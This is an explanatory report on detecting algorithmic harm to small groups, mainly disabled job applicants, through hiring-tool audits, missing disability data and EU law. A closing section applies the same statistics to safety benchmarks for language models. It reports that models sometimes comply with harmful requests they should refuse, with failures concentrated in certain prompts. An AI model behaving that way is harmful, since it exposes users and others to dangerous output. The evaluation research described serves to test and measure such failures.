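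Later work has repeated the point about variety more often than it has measured the consequences. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that disabled people may have more differences than similarities, and suggests that Indigenous and non-binary people may also be unusually varied groups. A review of the field, *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), found only eight papers on algorithmic discrimination against disabled people.

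### Averages over many jobs

An audit can also hide harm by averaging over jobs, and there is evidence of this from a tool in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, the vendor of game-based assessments mentioned earlier, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic or Latino applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which clearly passes.

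The researchers then calculated the ratios separately for each position. They counted an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. By that standard, the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions they could analyse for that group, and on Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group for each of these positions, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

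Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, an HRD article for human resources managers. She imagined a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The article describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. The shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position are 31% and 19%.

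Even fairly fine categories can hide these disparities. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, the group averages fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. The federal guidelines already called for a separate calculation for each job, but New York's pooled audits can merge different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately, and Bana advises employers to require this in vendor contracts.

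These results show adverse impact, which alone does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers could not measure how well the tool predicted job performance, and their data came from a single vendor. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied, and the analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 people reported their race. The records contain no information on disability. Most positions would have very few disabled applicants, so auditing each position separately would work better for race than for disability.

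Position-level rates can still hide harm if the same people keep getting rejected. Among people who applied to four positions, the tool rejected 10% from all four. If each decision had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 42%, it would have rejected roughly 3% from all four. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one unusual performance could affect many applications. Bommasani and colleagues compared this result with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US firms. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as chance would predict.

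Still, in a simulation that scored 939 of the applicants with 495 pymetrics models, at least 52 models recommended each person. But people do not apply to hundreds of jobs at random. When the simulation limited applicants to positions resembling their real choices, they had to apply to 25 before their chance of being rejected from all of them fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

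### Searching for harmed subgroups

If an auditor does not know which subgroup a tool harms, software can search for it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) begins with an extreme case. A population contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a tool selects all the Black men and white women but nobody else. It selects half of each sex and half of each race, so audits by sex and by race both show perfect parity. The researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. It can happen by accident, as it did when standard machine-learning methods produced similar disparities in their experiments on real data.

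An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every possible subgroup, because the people an imperfect tool gets wrong are themselves a subgroup that it treats unfairly. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to subgroups that a simple rule can define, such as a combination of recorded characteristics. Even then, there are soon too many combinations to check one at a time.

They treat the audit as a prediction problem. The auditor trains a second model to predict the tool's decisions from protected characteristics alone. If this model predicts better than a constant guess, the people it singles out form a subgroup with an unusual selection rate. They prove that searching for such subgroups is essentially as hard as this kind of learning, so no known method can guarantee an answer in reasonable time for every dataset. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, and the researchers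 used them to search for unequal error rates across 18 protected characteristics in a dataset on communities and crime.

For small subgroups, the main weakness is in the measure of unfairness:

weighted gap = subgroup's share of the population × difference between its selection rate and the overall rate

A tool passes if no subgroup's weighted gap exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose the 1,000 disabled applicants in the earlier example belong to a pool of 10,000, and the tool selects 20% of the pool overall but none of the 50 screen-reader users. Those users are 0.5% of the pool and their selection rate is 20 percentage points too low, so their weighted gap is 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001. A subgroup containing half of all applicants would have the same weighted gap if its rate differed by just 0.2 percentage points. Any limit that allows that trivial difference would also allow the tool to reject every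 screen-reader user. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets an auditor ignore small groups, and consider this necessary because rates in small groups are very uncertain.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed at about the same time, applies a related idea to predicted probabilities. If a model gives people a 70% chance of doing well in a job, about 70% of them should do well, and this should hold within each of a large collection of subgroups. This is difficult to check in hiring because employers don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Employers could partly solve this by taking Bana's advice in HRD to occasionally advance a small random sample of the people their tool would reject and follow their later performance. But the sample would contain few, if any, screen-reader users.

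Other programs search for "slices", sets of records on which a model makes unusually large errors. *FairTree* tested one of them, SliceLine, on simulated essay scores with four sample sizes and six sizes of disparity, 24 conditions in all. At its default settings, SliceLine found nothing in any condition, although 20 of them contained a real disparity. A more sensitive setting produced too many false alarms to be useful in small samples. With 100 essays and no real disparity, it reported one 94% of the time. The false alarm rate fell to 26% with 500 essays and 3% with 1,000, but with 1,000 essays SliceLine also missed most of the moderate disparities.

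The paper's fluctuation test orders people by a characteristic, such as age, and adds up the model's errors in that order. If the running total drifts further from its expected path than chance would explain, the method splits the group at that point and repeats the test in each part. It detected a moderate disparity 91% of the time for the minority of 100 described earlier, but 32% of the time for a minority of 50. With 50 people, it detected a disparity twice as large 94% of the time. The method also reliably found a penalty that affected only boys writing on one topic, a kind of combined effect that separate audits by sex and topic can underestimate. But when sex and topic were strongly related, it identified the true cause in only 66% of simulations.

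A search that examines many combinations of properties and reports the worst will exaggerate the harm, since part of that result is bad luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which studies failures of language models, treats SliceLine's results as candidates for further testing, including a combination of three properties with an error rate of 95%. An auditor can search half of the records and check the result on the other half, but this leaves fewer people for each step.

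### Finding groups that nobody recorded

These searches can find harm to screen-reader users only if the data record who uses a screen reader or something closely related to it. Newer slice-finding methods group records by their content to get around this. *BehaviorBox* (2025) attributes the change to the earlier methods' reliance on recorded categories that may be missing or irrelevant.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They used a general image model to convert each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance, added the diagnostic model's prediction, and sorted the images into 15 clusters. They formed the clusters on one set of images and measured the diagnostic model's accuracy on another set of about 22,000. Accuracy ranged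 from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, but only from 0.80 to about 0.94 across recorded categories such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

The worst cluster makes this contrast look stronger than it is. The diagnostic model wrongly diagnosed an enlarged heart in 98% of the healthy patients in this cluster, but the only clear feature the cluster's images shared was a high score from the model. Because the clustering used these scores, it was bound to group some false alarms together. Other clusters were more informative. In one that contained mostly men with a high body mass index, the model found only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for sick and for healthy patients) on 200 labelled pacemaker images rose from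 70.0% to 73.2%.

Several clusters had no clear explanation even though the dataset was unusually well annotated. Two with similar recorded features differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model found. The clusters also depended on which model the researchers used to describe the images. When they replaced the general image model with a biomedical one, the clusters reflected lung disease and older age, but the link with body mass index disappeared. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly criticizes such methods for finding groups that may be real but are hard for clinicians to interpret. A hospital can still use an unexplained cluster to identify X-rays that need a second look, but an employer with an unexplained cluster of rejected applicants would find it much harder to know what to fix.

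Clusters also have to contain enough similar cases. The smallest cluster in the X-ray study had 223 images. A person unlike anyone else in the data would end up in the nearest cluster.

### Treating outliers as the group

An auditor can compare everyone who is far from the average with everyone else, rather than looking for people who resemble one another. *Centering the Margins* (2023) tried this on software that detects toxic online comments. The idea came from disability studies, where scholars argue that people further from a society's idea of normal face greater adversity. The researchers took 20,589 comments labelled with the demographic groups they mentioned and used a standard algorithm to find the 5% with the most unusual combinations of labels, which they called demographic outliers. They also looked for text outliers, which are comments with unusual wording.

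Perspective, a toxicity detector developed by Google's sister company Jigsaw, had a 70% higher mean squared error on demographic outliers than on other comments when scoring identity attacks, and a 36% higher error when scoring general toxicity. A second model's error was 14% higher on demographic outliers, while a third model did about 2% better on them. The third model's error was 35% higher on text outliers, so an auditor who used only the demographic definition would have missed this weakness.

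More than half of the comments that mentioned physical disability were demographic outliers, as were more than half of those that mentioned Hinduism or bisexuality. Outliers mentioned an average of 3.7 identities, compared with 1.5 for other comments. The method can therefore bring together people whose separate intersectional groups would be too small to analyse.

It is less direct evidence about hiring, since the labels described the people mentioned in a comment, and nobody knew who had written the comment. An employer could apply the same idea to test timings or answer patterns, without asking who is disabled, and check whether the most unusual 5% of applicants had a much lower selection rate. But that rate would also be an average. If a tool rejected all the screen-reader users among the outliers and favoured people who were unusual because they answered very quickly, the two effects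 could cancel out. Some outliers might also be unusual for reasons relevant to the job.

### Would more representative data help?

Jutta Treviranus directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto and chairs the committee for Canada's standard on accessible AI. She thinks that collecting more data about the people AI fails, a common response to bias, cannot solve the problem for disabled people. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024), she argues that even with full proportional representation in the training data, "the machine will still side with the statistically average". She calls the resulting harm statistical discrimination, a term economists use for judging individuals by the average of their group.

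Treviranus's argument depends on how people's needs are distributed. She has spent decades asking people what they need to thrive, and in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average* she describes the distribution of those needs as a starburst. About 80% of the needs cluster in the central fifth of the space, and the remaining 20% are scattered through the rest. People at the edge are far from the centre and from one another, so data about one of them is of little use for understanding another.

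In the pool of 10,000 applicants, the 50 screen-reader users are 0.5% of the data. A model that gets all of them wrong loses at most half a percentage point of average accuracy, and a developer who chooses models by average accuracy would accept that loss for a slightly larger gain on other applicants. Doubling the dataset while keeping the same proportions would leave their share at 0.5%.

In *We Count*, presented to a workshop on machine learning for the web, Treviranus described her best-known evidence, a test from 2015. She tested models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections with the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards. Every model would have driven on and hit the friend. The developers said the models needed more data about wheelchair users. After they added a great deal of it, the models made the same decision with greater confidence, because they had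 learned from the data that wheelchairs move forwards.

Treviranus gives no figures for this case, and it supports a narrower conclusion than hers. The developers added data about wheelchair users in general, a mixed group, most of whom move forwards. The test does not show what would have happened with many examples of people moving backwards. More data can help people who share a need. Trewin reports that IBM greatly reduced the gap between Black women and white men in its face-analysis software by rebalancing the training data. Trewin also suggests separate speech-recognition models for deaf speakers, but agrees that better representation will always miss some outliers.

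Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, is more cautious. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), she argues that disability may not fit the categories on which AI systems depend, and that for some groups representative data may be practically impossible to obtain. Her main concern is the harm that trying to collect such data could do. Besides the risk of identification already described, pressure to collect more data could weaken people's right to keep a disability private. European law increasingly encourages developers to process sensitive data to correct bias. She argues that if the data cannot correct the bias, it is hard to claim that collecting it is necessary.

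Neither argument is a good reason to stop reporting results for subgroups. An audit needs far less data than training does. Fifty screen-reader users may be too few to train a model on how they differ from other applicants, but they are more than enough to show that it rejects all of them. In the pymetrics study, separate calculations for each position revealed disparities using data the vendor already had.

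Treviranus's centre, the Inclusive Design Research Centre, takes much the same view. It recommends that organisations assess AI tools separately for different disabilities before using them, and report accuracy for the worst-served subgroup alongside the average. It considers these assessments insufficient on their own because they still rely on statistics. It advises against relying on AI at all for a person whose circumstances are unlike anything in the training data.

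## People missing from the data: undisclosed disability and abandoned applications

An auditor can compare screen-reader users with other applicants only if the records show who uses a screen reader and those people received a score. Often neither is true, because many disabled applicants do not tell the employer about their disability, and an inaccessible test can lead others to abandon the application before the tool assesses them.

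### Why disability goes unrecorded

Applicants have good reason not to disclose a disability. Trewin cites a field experiment in which cover letters that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. *Supporting Employees with Disabilities*, by the Canadian research organisation Signal49, reports a survey of 1,000 working-age disabled adults conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. About 69% worried that disclosure could affect their chances of being hired.

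Among people who chose not to disclose a disability, 48.9% thought disclosure was unnecessary for doing their job, slightly more than the 47.4% who feared being treated differently. Others do not consider themselves disabled. Among respondents to a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte who said they were completely unable to do at least one physical or cognitive activity, over a third identified with none of the terms the survey offered. The question "Are you disabled?" on a form would probably miss many of them.

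The Americans with Disabilities Act also stops employers from asking applicants about disabilities before a job offer. This rule protects applicants from employers who would knowingly reject them because of a disability, but it doesn't help an applicant whose screen reader slows them down on a timed test.

Federal contractors were an exception for more than a decade because they had to invite applicants and employees to identify themselves as disabled on a standard form. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026), a rule published on August 21 and effective a month later, ended that requirement. Lawyers interpret the rule differently. Goldstein, writing for the law firm Littler, concludes that employers may no longer invite applicants to identify themselves, because the department now holds that the Act bars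 such questions without exception. Another firm, Baird Holm, says only that contractors are "no longer required" to ask. Under either reading, a cautious employer will probably stop asking, which will leave its auditor with no disability data on applicants.

### How many people disclose

Published rates of disability disclosure at work range from about 4% to 88%, mostly because they measure different things. The highest comes from an early 2024 Deloitte survey of 10,000 people with disabilities, chronic health conditions or neurodivergence, in which 88% had told at least one person at work and 78% had told human resources (Fortune, 2024). But everyone in the sample had been willing to tell Deloitte, and telling a colleague leaves no record for an auditor.

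Of the employed people Signal49 surveyed, 70.7% had told their current employer about their disability, and 57.0% had told prospective employers when applying for jobs. The second figure is more relevant to a hiring audit, but it may still be too high, because it can include people who mentioned a disability only at a final interview, long after software had ranked the applicants.

The lowest figures are percentages of all workers. HR Brew (2023) compares a Disability:IN report, in which about 4% of workers identified themselves as disabled, with a Boston Consulting Group survey of 28,000 people in 14 countries, in which about 25% said they had a disability or health condition. The survey question was much broader, so concealment explains only part of the gap.

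For England's National Health Service, NHS England's *NHS Workforce Disability Equality Standard* allows a closer comparison because it draws on both the electronic staff record and a staff survey. According to HSJ, a health service trade journal, the share of staff with a disability on the record rose from 3.4% in 2020 to 3.7% in 2021, and the status of more than 20% was unknown. People in higher salary bands were less likely to declare a disability. RDaSH's *Workforce disability equality standard (WDES) annual report 2025* gives both measures for one NHS trust. It found that 27.1% of staff reported a long-term condition or illness, but only 9.88% had a disability on the staff record, which was still well above the national figure of 5.7%. The trust's recorded share was little more than a third of the share reporting a long-term condition or illness, though not everyone in the latter group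 is disabled.

The same report compares selection rates by disability, which New York's audits do not. Across the NHS, shortlisted non-disabled applicants were 1.20 times as likely to get the job as shortlisted disabled applicants, an impact ratio of 0.83. At RDaSH the ratio was 0.88. Both pass the four-fifths rule. Among disabled applicants, however, the ratios can count only those who reached the shortlist and whose disability the employer knew about.

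### What missing labels do to the ratio

Which disabled people disclose affects an audit more than how many do. In this illustration, 1,000 disabled people and 9,000 others apply for jobs. The tool selects 10% of the disabled applicants and 20% of the others, and its decisions are the same in every row. The rows differ only in who is recorded as disabled. Anyone who does not disclose counts as non-disabled.

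| Who discloses | Recorded as disabled: selected | Everyone else: selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disabled applicants | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 1,800 of 9,000 (20%) | 0.50 |
| A random 30% | 30 of 300 (10%) | 1,870 of 9,700 (19.3%) | 0.52 |
| 30% who fare better than the rest | 54 of 300 (18%) | 1,846 of 9,700 (19.0%) | 0.95 |
| 30% who fare worse than the rest | 15 of 300 (5%) | 1,885 of 9,700 (19.4%) | 0.26 |

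When a random 30% disclose, the ratio barely moves. The 700 people who don't disclose are counted in the comparison group and lower its selection rate, but only slightly, because they are a small part of it. The bigger problem is the reduced sample size. Three hundred people are still enough to detect a halved selection rate, which takes about 108, but not a disparity at the four-fifths line, which takes about 750. The problem is worse for subgroups. If 30% of 50 screen-reader users disclose, the auditor has 15 people, one more than the minimum needed to show total exclusion.

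The third row shows almost none of the harm because the audit counts the 700 people who did not disclose their disability as non-disabled. The tool selected only 46 of them, or 6.6%. Adding more applicants with the same pattern would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the estimate.

This pattern could easily arise in practice. An applicant who discloses may get extra time or a different format and do well, while one who doesn't disclose struggles with the standard test. Among Signal49's respondents, 53.6% gave the need for an accommodation as a reason for disclosing. But the fourth row is also plausible, since people may disclose because their difficulties are severe, or the employer may treat them worse once it knows. An auditor who sees only the 300 cannot tell which row applies.

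### An experiment with incomplete labels

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied a related question by hiding some of the labels in complete data. The data came from the American Community Survey, a US government survey, and the models predicted outcomes such as income and employment. Each simulated audit compared five methods, including an ordinary model with no fairness correction, and used a fixed rule to recommend one. One version of the rule chose the method with the smallest gap in error rates between groups, provided its accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary model's.

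Tomar ran the audit on 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed, hiding the race and sex labels of between 20% and 100% of the people. Tomar hid labels at random in some runs and much more often for people outside the largest group in others.

Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. But when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8%. The rerun also drew different records, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Tomar concludes only that hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than repeating the whole audit did.

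The exception was an audit with no labels, where the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time. Two of the methods rely on labels, and without them they produced exactly the same results as the ordinary model, so in some cases only the name of the recommended method changed. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

These results don't show how missing labels distort a measured gap. Tomar hid the labels from the methods but used the true ones to measure disparities and choose between methods. A person's chance of losing their label didn't depend on how well the model treated them, which makes the ratio of 0.95 in the table misleading. The audit also dropped any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. For these reasons, the study is not grounds for reassurance about disability.

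It does give a separate reason to be careful with remedies. One method sets different cut-offs for each group to equalize their error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made things worse by at least one measure for combinations of the two. Rerunning the ordinary model did so in 55.0% of comparable cases. The method also reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both across the population and for the worst-served combined group, so it achieved equality mainly by serving everyone badly. Few of these models were accurate enough to pass the audit's own rule. Among those that were, the rate of worsening was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from the 55.0% baseline.

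Tomar proposes that every audit report nine things, including how many people have unknown status, whether labels are missing at random or more often in some groups, and how much the conclusions change in a rerun. New York already requires the count of unknowns. Explaining why labels are missing is harder for disability, because a disabled person can leave the question blank or answer "no".

### Applicants who leave before scoring

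A selection rate counts only people the tool assessed. Suppose 200 screen-reader users start an online application, but the test does not work properly with their software and 150 give up. The tool scores the remaining 50 and selects ten.

selection rate of those scored = 10 ÷ 50 = 20%

selection rate of those who started = 10 ÷ 200 = 5%

If the tool also selects 20% of the other applicants it scores, an audit reports an impact ratio of 1.00. Now suppose that 5% of those other applicants abandon the test. Their rate from the start is 19%, and the ratio becomes 5 ÷ 19, or 0.26. The general relationship is

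ratio from the start = ratio of completion rates × ratio of selection rates among those scored

In the example, that is (25% ÷ 95%) × 1.00. A standard audit calculates only the last factor. Full disclosure would not help either, because the 150 people are not in the data the auditor receives.

People who get through a badly designed test may also be unusually skilled or persistent. If the tool had selected 15 of the 50, their selection rate would have been 30%. The tool would have appeared to favour screen-reader users in the audit, even though it would have selected only 7.5% of those who started.

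*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) draws on a workshop of 40 disability advocates, disabled people, researchers and practitioners to describe ways hiring technology could exclude people. A screening model that learned from the current workforce may exclude the first applicant to use a sign language interpreter. An applicant whose face shows little expression may get a low score from software that analyses video. These are scenarios, and the paper does not estimate how often they happen. Because these applicants receive scores, an audit of scores could in principle find the harm, but it would miss someone who cannot press the "submit" button and so never receives a score.

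Accommodations can remove people from the data too. If an employer lets a blind applicant skip the test and speak to a recruiter, the tool never scores that person. If the employer takes too long to arrange an alternative, the vacancy may close before the applicant can use it. Signal49 found that 26.9% of people requesting accommodations at work complained of slow processes, and 20.0% reported outright refusals.

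Employers can measure drop-out without asking anyone about disability by counting how many people start and finish each step. The overall drop-out rate may not reveal much, because if 10,000 people start and 150 of them use screen readers, losing all 150 adds only 1.5 percentage points. A cluster of people stopping at the same question is a better clue, and the employer can then try that question with a screen reader. These counts still miss people who read that the job required a timed test and never started.

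### Ways to fill the gaps

One option is to infer disability from other information. Trewin and colleagues point out that disability can affect the time a person takes on a task, the school they attended or the gaps in their employment history, so software might use these details as proxies. But errors in a proxy can hide a disparity. Suppose a proxy correctly flags 60% of the 1,000 disabled applicants and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,000 others. It flags 1,500 people, of whom 900 are not disabled. If the errors are unrelated to selection, the tool selects 16% of the flagged group and 19.5% of everyone else, giving a ratio of 0.82, which passes even though the true ratio is 0.50.

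An auditor who knows the proxy's error rates can use them to calculate the true figures, but learning those rates requires a sample of people whose disability status is known. The errors must also be unrelated to selection, which is unlikely if the hiring tool itself penalizes slow answers or employment gaps. Inference also raises an ethical problem because it attaches a disability label to people who chose not to disclose a disability, and to many who don't have one.

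Voluntary surveys respect that choice. Signal49 recommends that employers use confidential surveys to ask what support people need, without trying to identify who is disabled. A question such as "Did you use a screen reader or magnifier for this test?" also helps an audit because it asks how people used the tool, so it can reach someone who would never tick a box marked "disabled". To be useful, the answers must be linked to hiring decisions, which rules out full anonymity. The survey must also reach people who abandoned the test, and one on the final page would miss all 150 of them.

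A trusted third party could hold applicants' answers so that the employer never sees them. It would use a code to match the answers to hiring decisions and give the employer only group results. This might persuade more applicants to disclose, although being independent of the employer does not make an organisation trustworthy. Trewin describes how ACT, which runs a standardized test for US college applicants, passed students' disability information to colleges and sold it to third parties. Disabled students sued over the disclosures to colleges.

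The auditor can also leave the missing data unfilled and calculate bounds on the impact ratio, as Gerchick and colleagues did for applicants of unknown race or sex. Take the third row of the table, where the tool selected 54 of the 300 people who disclosed and 1,900 applicants in all. Suppose outside surveys suggest that about 1,000 applicants are disabled. The impact ratio is 0.26 if the tool selected none of the 700 who did not disclose, and 5.9 if it selected all of them. Those bounds are too far apart to be useful, but if the auditor assumes that the 700 were selected at no higher a rate than the people who disclosed, the upper bound falls to 0.94.

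A tipping point is even more informative. In this case, the ratio falls below 0.8 if the tool selected 101 or fewer of the 700, a rate of about 14.4%. The audit's reported 0.95 therefore depends on an assumption about applicants whose disability the data does not record, and readers can judge whether that assumption is safe. This calculation needs no new personal data, but it does need a credible estimate of how many applicants are disabled, and general population figures may not fit the people who apply for a particular job.

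### Collecting more sensitive data under European law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats health information as a special category of data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software, use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

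The new article extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Employers as well as vendors can now rely on it. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can come from how a deployer uses a system, and detecting it serves a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must limit reuse of the data and apply security measures such as pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. The article expressly does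 not require deployers to look for bias, or require anyone to look for it in systems that are not high-risk.

Two of these conditions make it harder to analyze small groups statistically. Employers with few disabled applicants need to pool their records, but the ban on access by other parties appears to prevent them from sharing disability data under this article, either with each other or with a trusted third party. A third party might avoid the problem by collecting the answers directly from applicants, but it would need its own legal ground, such as their explicit consent. The deletion rule limits how many years of records an employer can accumulate.

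Privacy advocates would oppose loosening either condition. In a January 2026 opinion summarized by The National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that the processing be strictly necessary, clearly defined in scope and subject to robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, still believes the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data, and notes that it postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. Companies thus gained wider permission to process disability data well before many of them have to meet the duties that are supposed to justify it.

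Duell-Piening warns in Verfassungsblog that a few linked characteristics, such as migration background, sexual orientation and disability, may be enough to identify someone even after their name is removed. Researchers have also extracted some personal data from trained models, which developers once assumed was impossible, and rare information may be especially exposed. Duell-Piening also objects to coercion, such as requiring people to give unnecessary personal information to obtain an essential service. A job application that applicants cannot continue without answering a disability question would come close to this.

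White adds in *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities* that some people cannot give informed consent to data collection, or would find the choice very hard to understand. White expects disabled people to benefit from technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. But for small groups, the noise can be as large as the number being measured. An error of ten people hardly changes the selection rate when a tool selects 1,800 of 9,000 applicants. When it selects ten of 50, the same error could make the 20% selection rate look like zero or 40%.

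The case for collecting disability data therefore depends on the suspected harm. An employer can test whether a form works with a screen reader, so it would struggle to show that it needed anyone's medical details for that purpose. Inspecting the web page will not reveal whether a scoring model marks down people with depression, however, and disability data may be the only direct way to measure that effect. Even then, collecting the data is worth the risk only if enough people will disclose to support a comparison.

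A second EU omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR, including its definition of personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that EU member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21 that would free more personal data for AI training. The changes were still only planned in mid-November, when the news site Netzpolitik, in its series *Digitaler Omnibus*, covered a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. One of those is the right to request their own data, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights at work.

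## Rare failures in the evaluation of AI models

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have to find harms that affect few of their users. They have an advantage over auditors of hiring software because they can write as many test questions as they like and nobody has to disclose a disability. But ChatGPT alone reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day, yet a test of a few thousand messages would almost certainly miss it.

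### What a benchmark average measures

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, the texts that users send to a model. Many are requests that the model should refuse. The tester usually sends each prompt once, and a person or a second model judges whether the response is harmful. The result is an average:

failure rate = number of harmful responses ÷ number of prompts

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They found that 79% used a pass–fail proportion like this as their main or only measure, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between degrees of harm.

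The average can miss a rare failure because no prompt in the set provokes it, or because a prompt that sometimes provokes it happened to get a safe response. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only for known kinds of failure, using prepared triggers. Five covered problems that researchers have documented but safety testers seldom check, including unequal harm to vulnerable groups.

A benchmark also gives every prompt equal weight, although users send some kinds far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real conversations. By that formula, the model Claude 3 Haiku would answer a hateful or toxic request in about 7 of every 100,000 uses and a sexual one in about 900, although its refusal rates for the two are 95% and 85%. (Their own table puts the sexual requests at about 120, which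 does not follow from the formula.)

### The rule of three

Suppose a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tester runs *n* independent trials, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

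p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would allow 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The earlier calculation for total exclusion works the same way, but counts selections instead of failures. If a tool selects none of fourteen applicants, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 19.3% on their selection rate, just below the usual rate of 20% in that example.

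*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to published benchmarks. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and a 59% chance on AdvBench. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set in the review has 2,100. A clean result on those 2,100 would still put the failure rate below 0.14%.

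That bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Suppose a tester sends ten prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. The average failure rate for those ten prompts is probably below 0.3%. But because the tester has tried only ten prompts, up to 26% of all similar prompts could fail every time. The number of responses therefore overstates how much the tester has learned about other prompts.

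### Asking the same question again

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 prompts to four models, three times each at a temperature of zero. 81.7% of the prompt and model pairs had no failures in the three responses. A small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts produced failures all three times.

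Failures averaged 14.4% of responses, so they were not rare, but they were concentrated in certain prompts. The worst model failed in 31.9% of responses. If those failures had been spread randomly across its prompts, about 32% of the prompts would have had three clean responses out of three, but about two thirds did. Some concentration was likely because a model tends to repeat itself at a temperature of zero. Even so, very few prompts had a failure rate near the 14.4% average.

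Another version of the study, Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), used about 90 prompts and collected 100 responses to each. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures after 100 responses than after three. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing understates the risk. It does understate the share of prompts that can fail, because the observed share can only rise with more responses, but a single response per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate.

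The definition of failure mattered as much as the number of tries. When Broadwater counted only harmful responses, Gemma 3N, a small Google model, failed about four times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Also counting responses that should have been refusals raised the ratio to eleven. Adding gibberish, which GPT-OSS produced in 6% of responses, lowered it to 2.5.

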